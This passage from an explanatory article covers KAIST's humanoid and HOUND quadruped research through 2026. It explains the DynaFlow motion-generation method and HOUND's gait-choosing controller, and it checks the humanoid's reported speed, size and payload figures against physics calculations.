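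The mix of movements on the soccer field was less unusual, because the much lighter G1 had also moonwalked, sprinted and run around obstacles. After the Beijing races, the sports scientist Parunchaya Jamkrajang said better turns and independent decisions would be more impressive than more speed, according to AsiaOne. The soccer video shows v0.7 changing direction, but the speed and radius of its turns are unknown.

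The KAIST humanoid differs from the others most clearly in who built it and how much of its development is public. Park's laboratory built a full-size humanoid around motors, gears and motor drivers of its own design. Unitree and X-Humanoid also develop their own joints, but *Chasing Autonomy* and *SPRINT*, both from university teams, used Unitree robots. Park's laboratory had also published the design of the hopping leg, including the number of teeth on each gear in the knee, while Unitree has not given exact specifications for the motors and gears in its sprinting H1.

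## June to October 2026: from running and kicking toward useful work

Park's laboratory followed the soccer video with research on four-legged robots. Two of its papers suggest how the humanoid might learn to do more. One, listed for the 2026 robotics conference ICRA, describes a way to turn recorded movement into motor commands. The other, in the July issue of *Science Robotics*, describes a controller for HOUND that senses the ground ahead and chooses a gait. In October the humanoid appeared in public again, with figures for how much it can lift.

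### From recorded movement to motor commands

Motion tracking uses trial and error to find the motor commands missing from a recording. *DynaFlow* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2025) finds these commands by building a physics simulator into the network that generates the movement.

The network uses flow matching, a way of learning to turn random numbers into something that resembles a set of examples. Training mixes an example movement, $X_1$, with random noise, $X_0$:

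$$X_t = (1-t)X_0 + tX_1$$

The mixture is pure noise when $t$ is 0 and the untouched example when $t$ is 1. The network receives the mixture and has to work out the example behind it. To generate a new movement, the software starts from noise and moves toward the network's current guess, $\hat X_1$, at a rate of

$$\frac{\hat X_1 - X_t}{1-t}$$

Suppose a joint is at 0.7 radians in the example and −0.5 in the noise. When $t$ is 0.25, the mixture is −0.2. If the network correctly guesses 0.7, the rate is 0.9 ÷ 0.75 = 1.2, which is the rate needed to go from −0.5 to 0.7 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1.

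An ordinary flow-matching network guesses the movement directly, and nothing prevents it from guessing one in which the feet sink into the floor. DynaFlow's network proposes motor commands instead. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The network receives the noisy movement, the robot's current state and the speed command. It proposes 16 successive sets of joint targets, enough for about a third of a second.
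2. A simulator applies these commands from the starting position and calculates the resulting movement.
3. The software compares this movement with the example.
4. It traces the error back through the simulator to find out how each command should have been different, and adjusts the network.

The error that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert W \odot (\hat X_1 - X_1)\rVert^2\right], \qquad \hat X_1 = \Phi(x_0, \hat U)$$

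Here $\hat U$ is the set of proposed commands, $x_0$ is the starting state and $\Phi$ is the simulator. $W$ sets how much each part of the movement counts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many examples, noise samples and values of $t$.

The fourth step requires a differentiable simulator, which can calculate how a small change in a command would change the movement. Suppose a knee ends up 0.1 radians short of the example, and each extra 0.01 radians in its target would have moved it 0.004 further. The target was about 0.25 radians too low, so training shifts the network toward proposing higher targets. RL receives only a score for each attempt, so it has to find the right direction by trying variations.

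The last step of generation goes all the way to $\hat X_1$, a movement that the simulator has produced, so every final movement follows the simulator's physics, though not necessarily the real world's. For example, the simulator's floor is slightly soft, so the feet can still sink into it a little. For the real robot, a single step from the noise was enough.

### A gallop from a single recording

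Lee and colleagues tested the method on two datasets. The first contained about 12,000 simulated five-second trots and bounds, or 16.7 hours in all. In a bound, the front legs move as one pair and the hind legs as another. The second was a single 2.54-second gallop, recorded from a German Shepherd and retargeted to the Go1, a four-legged Unitree robot. The Go1 could not have performed the gallop as recorded, because its feet would have gone as much as five centimetres into the floor.

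The researchers measured how far each instant of a generated movement was from anything the robot could physically do, and how far the whole movement strayed from the example. With the simulated gaits, DynaFlow's physical error was close to zero, about as low as a model trained with the true motor commands. The gallop was harder. A standard flow-matching model reproduced the physically impossible parts of the recording, and a separate tracking controller removed them but lost much of the original movement. Only DynaFlow kept both errors low. It removed most of the contact errors and reduced the body's pitching from nearly 30 degrees to about 20, and the feet still landed in the order of a gallop.

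The real Go1 then trotted and bounded at up to 2 metres per second. It also switched smoothly between the two gaits at 1.5 metres per second, although the training data contained no transitions. In a stricter test, the researchers calculated nine seconds of commands in advance and let the robot execute them without correction. It covered four metres and stayed inside a corridor one metre wide. Small errors normally accumulate quickly without correction, so the simulated movement must have been close to the real one. The Go1 also galloped, using speed measurements from motion-capture cameras.

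The gallop is an example of learning from one demonstration, but it doesn't show that a humanoid could learn a job this way. A gallop repeats one stride and involves only the robot's own body. The loss measures only how closely that body matches the recording. If the recording showed someone picking up a box, a robot could match it perfectly and leave the box on the floor. To teach the job, the designers would have to add the box to the simulator, with its weight and the grip of the hands, and include its position in the loss. Lee and colleagues name humanoids and handling objects as future work, and their video includes an early demonstration with a ball.

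### HOUND chooses its gait

Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, used no recordings for HOUND's new controller. They calculated movements and their motor torques together, so there were no missing commands to recover.

They modelled HOUND as a single rigid body seen from the side, which can move forwards, rise and fall, and pitch. For a stride to repeat, the ground has to give back all the vertical momentum that gravity takes away:

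$$\int_0^T (F_{\text{front}} + F_{\text{hind}})\,dt = mgT$$

The two forces are the upward pushes on the front and hind legs, $m$ is the robot's mass, and $T$ is the length of a cycle. Suppose the 45-kilogram robot bounds, and each pair of legs carries half the load but is on the ground for only 0.13 of every 0.34 seconds. While on the ground, each pair has to push with an average force of about 580 newtons, or 1.3 times the robot's weight.

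The researchers produced 180,000 short movements this way in eight minutes, making 15.5 hours of motion in total. Solving the equations took about 22 microseconds per movement, or four seconds in total, so nearly all of the eight minutes was spent preparing and saving the data. Half of the movements were trots and half were bounds, all on flat ground, at speeds from 2 metres per second backwards to 7 metres per second forwards.

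From this data, a network learned to compress the robot's state into 16 numbers. Two further networks, one for each gait, learned to turn those numbers into joint torques. RL then trained a policy that controls the robot through these networks. A hundred times a second, the policy supplies the 16 numbers and a correction for each joint, and twice a second it can change gait. The torque on a joint is

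$$\tau = \tau_{\text{dec}} + K_p(q_{\text{default}} - q + 0.2\,a) - K_d\dot q$$

This is the spring-like formula from the hopping leg with an extra term, $\tau_{\text{dec}}$, for the torque from the gait network. The correction is $a$, and the stiffness $K_p$ is 80, so a correction of 1 adds 16 newton-metres. Corrections matter most where the flat, side-view data doesn't help. They supplied much of the torque when HOUND jumped over a log, and all the torque for moving its legs sideways. When a leg broke during a walk, the policy relied more on corrections and the robot kept its balance.

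Kang and colleagues also switched off the gait networks in a simulated test, and the success rate fell from 94.6 to 2.9 percent. The drop shows how much the finished policy relies on them, but almost any policy would fail without a component it had trained with. A policy trained from scratch without the calculated movements is a fairer comparison. It used about as much energy per unit of distance, but its success rate varied a lot across types of terrain.

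### What HOUND sees, and how fast it went

HOUND finds obstacles with a depth camera and a LiDAR scanner. One network learned to summarise the simulator's exact map of the ground for the policy. A second network learned to produce the same summary from simulated sensor readings, so that the real robot could use the summary too.

The camera has a range of about three metres. At 4 metres per second, HOUND covers two metres between gait decisions, so the camera alone would cover little more than the distance to the next decision. The LiDAR extends the range to five metres. Hard landings subjected the LiDAR to more than ten times the acceleration of gravity and sometimes shut it down. The shutdowns stopped only after the team mounted it on a 3D-printed shock absorber.

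The robot completed a 1.1-kilometre course across the campus and 340 metres of forest trail with fallen trees and exposed roots. Indoors it jumped off a 90-centimetre step. It also leapt over a 60-centimetre step, reaching 4.25 metres per second on the way. HOUND had already climbed a 58-centimetre obstacle without cameras, so the advance is mainly in speed and in handling drops and gaps that a blind robot can't anticipate.

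In its July announcement, KAIST gives a peak speed of 6 metres per second over rugged terrain. This was not a running speed on level ground. HOUND reached it while jumping down three steps, each 30 centimetres high, just before it landed. A 90-centimetre fall by itself produces a downward speed of

$$\sqrt{2 \times 9.81 \times 0.9} \approx 4.2 \text{ m/s}$$

HOUND bounded over stairs at a commanded speed of 4.3 metres per second. It is unclear whether the published figure includes downward movement. If it does, HOUND may have moved forward no faster than commanded, because a body moving forward at 4.3 metres per second and down at 4.2 has a combined speed of 6.0.

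In tests at a commanded 2 metres per second, HOUND's policy chose gaits suited to the obstacle, trotting over one 17.5 centimetres high and bounding over one of 44 centimetres. In simulation, Kang and colleagues compared the policy with versions that could only trot or only bound, on seven types of terrain, in three speed ranges and by three measures. Their percentages imply that the policy came first in 28 of these 63 comparisons, bounding in 20 and trotting in 15. A fixed gait won more than half the time, but the policy was on average only about 5 percent behind the best result, compared with 13 percent for bounding and 25 for trotting. On unpredictable terrain, this consistency is more useful to a robot than being the best on one type of ground.

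### What would have to change for two legs

In July 2026, the team told the South Korean newspaper Financial News that the method could work equally well on two-legged robots. In a video, Kang and colleagues show early results with HOUND on its hind legs. A government programme for agile humanoids in industry helped fund their work, so they probably plan to transfer the method to the humanoid.

The movement data would need the biggest change. The side-view model leaves out sideways balance, which matters less for HOUND because it usually has feet on both sides of its body. A biped stands on one foot at every step. If that foot is 10 centimetres to one side of a centre of mass 90 centimetres up, the body starts to tip sideways at

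$$a = \frac{0.1}{0.9} \times 9.81 \approx 1.1 \text{ m/s}^2$$

and moves about five centimetres in 0.3 seconds. A biped trained on side-view data would have to get all of its sideways balance from the corrections. A three-dimensional model would be a better start.

The model also treats the whole robot as one rigid body and ignores the effect of its swinging legs. A humanoid's legs are a large part of its total mass, and its arms have to counter the twist they produce, so the data would need to include the limbs' momentum. The gaits would be walking, running and perhaps jumping instead of trotting and bounding, and a badly timed change of gait would be more dangerous because the robot would have only one other foot to catch its fall.

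Turning is another limit, even for a four-legged robot. In training, commands above 2 metres per second kept the robot within about three degrees of straight ahead and included no sideways movement. Kang and colleagues list rapid turns and sideways walking as future work. A robot carrying parts between machines would need both, and its load might block a camera's view of the floor in front of its feet.

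### Two appearances in October

KAIST planned to show the humanoid on 13 October at Physical AI KOREA 2026, an event in Daejeon. Two days earlier, 정 (2026) reported in *배충식 KAIST 총장, 아이언맨 되다* that Park's team would present a humanoid able to carry at least 15 kilograms. Because this preview came before the event, it is not evidence that the robot carried such a load there. Hyun Myung's team was also due to present its navigation technology, but the preview lists it separately from the humanoid.

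According to the preview, KAIST also intends to develop technology that many robots and industries can share, rather than concentrate on perfecting one machine. Actuators come first on its list, so Park's motors and gears could be useful to industry even if this humanoid never works in a factory.

A week later, on 20 October, the robot appeared before a parliamentary committee holding its annual audit at KAIST. Hwang Jung-a, a lawmaker and KAIST graduate, introduced it. The robot is 180 centimetres tall, weighs 72.5 kilograms and can lift 20 kilograms, according to 박 (2026) in *황정아 의원, 국감장서 KAIST 휴머노이드 소개…문워크 춤도*.

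These figures don't match the 165 centimetres and 75 kilograms published earlier. If the engineers had simply enlarged the same design to 180 centimetres, its weight would have grown with the cube of its height:

$$75 \times \left(\frac{180}{165}\right)^3 \approx 97 \text{ kg}$$

The robot at the audit was 25 kilograms lighter than that. It may be a new version with a lighter structure, or the earlier figures may have described the planned design. The half kilogram in the new figure suggests that someone weighed the actual robot. The accounts of the audit don't give a version number, so it isn't certain that this was v0.7.

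In *국감 현장에서 '문워크' 춘 휴머노이드*, 정 (2026) describes how Hwang gave the robot a light push during the demonstration and it regained its balance. The robot then left the room moonwalking to a Michael Jackson song. It did not lift anything. Hwang told the committee that the robot uses motions the AI taught itself. This is true in the sense that RL finds the motor commands, but the moonwalk probably began with a human example or a reward that described the step.

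The occasion was partly political. Two weeks earlier, another lawmaker had brought two Chinese humanoids before the same committee to show how far ahead China's industry was. Chinese companies shipped more than 97 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, according to market research cited by 안 (2026), in *국감장에 등장한 中 휴머노이드*. The push and the dance suited the committee, but the legs had already done both in the 2025 video.

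### Why 25 kilograms

Park is aiming for a payload of at least 25 kilograms, well above what most humanoids on the market can carry, according to Popular Science. The target comes from conditions in South Korean factories, where a robot that can carry only light objects would be little help. The factories are short of workers because the workforce is ageing and few young people want jobs in welding or on assembly lines. Older skilled workers and foreign labourers fill only some of the gap.

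A heavy load affects both balance and the motors. The table assumes a 72.5-kilogram robot that holds the load 40 centimetres in front of its centre of mass. The knee torque is calculated as it was earlier for the duck walk, with the robot standing on one leg, the knee bent to 100 degrees and leg segments 42 centimetres long. The last column assumes that leg torque grows in proportion to total weight, and heat with the square of the torque.

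| Load | Where the figure comes from | Forward shift of the centre of mass | Torque on one knee | Extra heat in the leg motors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 kg | Preview of the 13 October event | 6.9 cm | 276 N·m | 46% |
| 20 kg | Report of the 20 October audit | 8.6 cm | 292 N·m | 63% |
| 25 kg | Park's target | 10.3 cm | 308 N·m | 81% |

The toes of a 20-centimetre foot are only 10 centimetres from its middle. To carry 25 kilograms, the robot would have to lean back or hold the load closer, as a person does. The knee torque approaches the hopping leg's peak of 320 newton-metres. If a 180-centimetre robot has proportionally longer legs, its knee would need about 336 newton-metres, so the robot would have to use both legs or bend less deeply.

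Heat may be harder to solve. A jump needs high torque for a fraction of a second, while carrying a box across a factory needs it for minutes, and with low gearing the motor has to hold more of the load. A useful payload figure would therefore include how long and how far the robot can carry the weight, but the October reports give neither.

Other South Korean humanoids have lifted lighter loads, but in public. At a trade show that opened on 4 November, AeiROBOT's ALICE M5 lifted an eight-kilogram dumbbell, and the company's ALICE M2 picked up a shelf holding four water bottles and set it down on a desk, according to *'K팝 칼군무 추고 8kg 덤벨까지'* (설, 2026).

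Factory work also takes more than strength. At a forum in Seoul on 22 October, Lee Si-haeng of LG AI Research said that people still do the fifth of jobs that is hardest to automate, such as inserting and inspecting parts. Robots remain clumsy with their hands and struggle in unfamiliar surroundings, though they can be quick at a narrow task. In a parcel-sorting contest in May, a robot from the American company Figure took 2.83 seconds per parcel, while a person took 2.79. *로봇이 공장에 들어오려면?* (홍, 2026) reports that another speaker, Hwang Jung-hoon of the Korea Electronics Technology Institute, said humanoids had yet to prove safe and reliable enough to work beside people. Carrying heavy boxes needs less dexterity than fitting parts, so it may be a sensible first job for Park's robot, but the load makes a fall more dangerous to anyone nearby.

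By the end of October 2026, there was no report that the humanoid had met any of the three targets its team set in September 2025. The highest published speed was still the 3.5 metres per second reported by Popular Science, short of the target of 4.0. The highest published step was just over 30 centimetres, short of the target of 40, and HOUND's much higher jumps don't count because it has four legs. The team has not reported an attempt to climb a ladder. There is also no report that the humanoid has met Park's payload target. The highest figure given for it is 20 kilograms, and no published account describes it lifting that weight.
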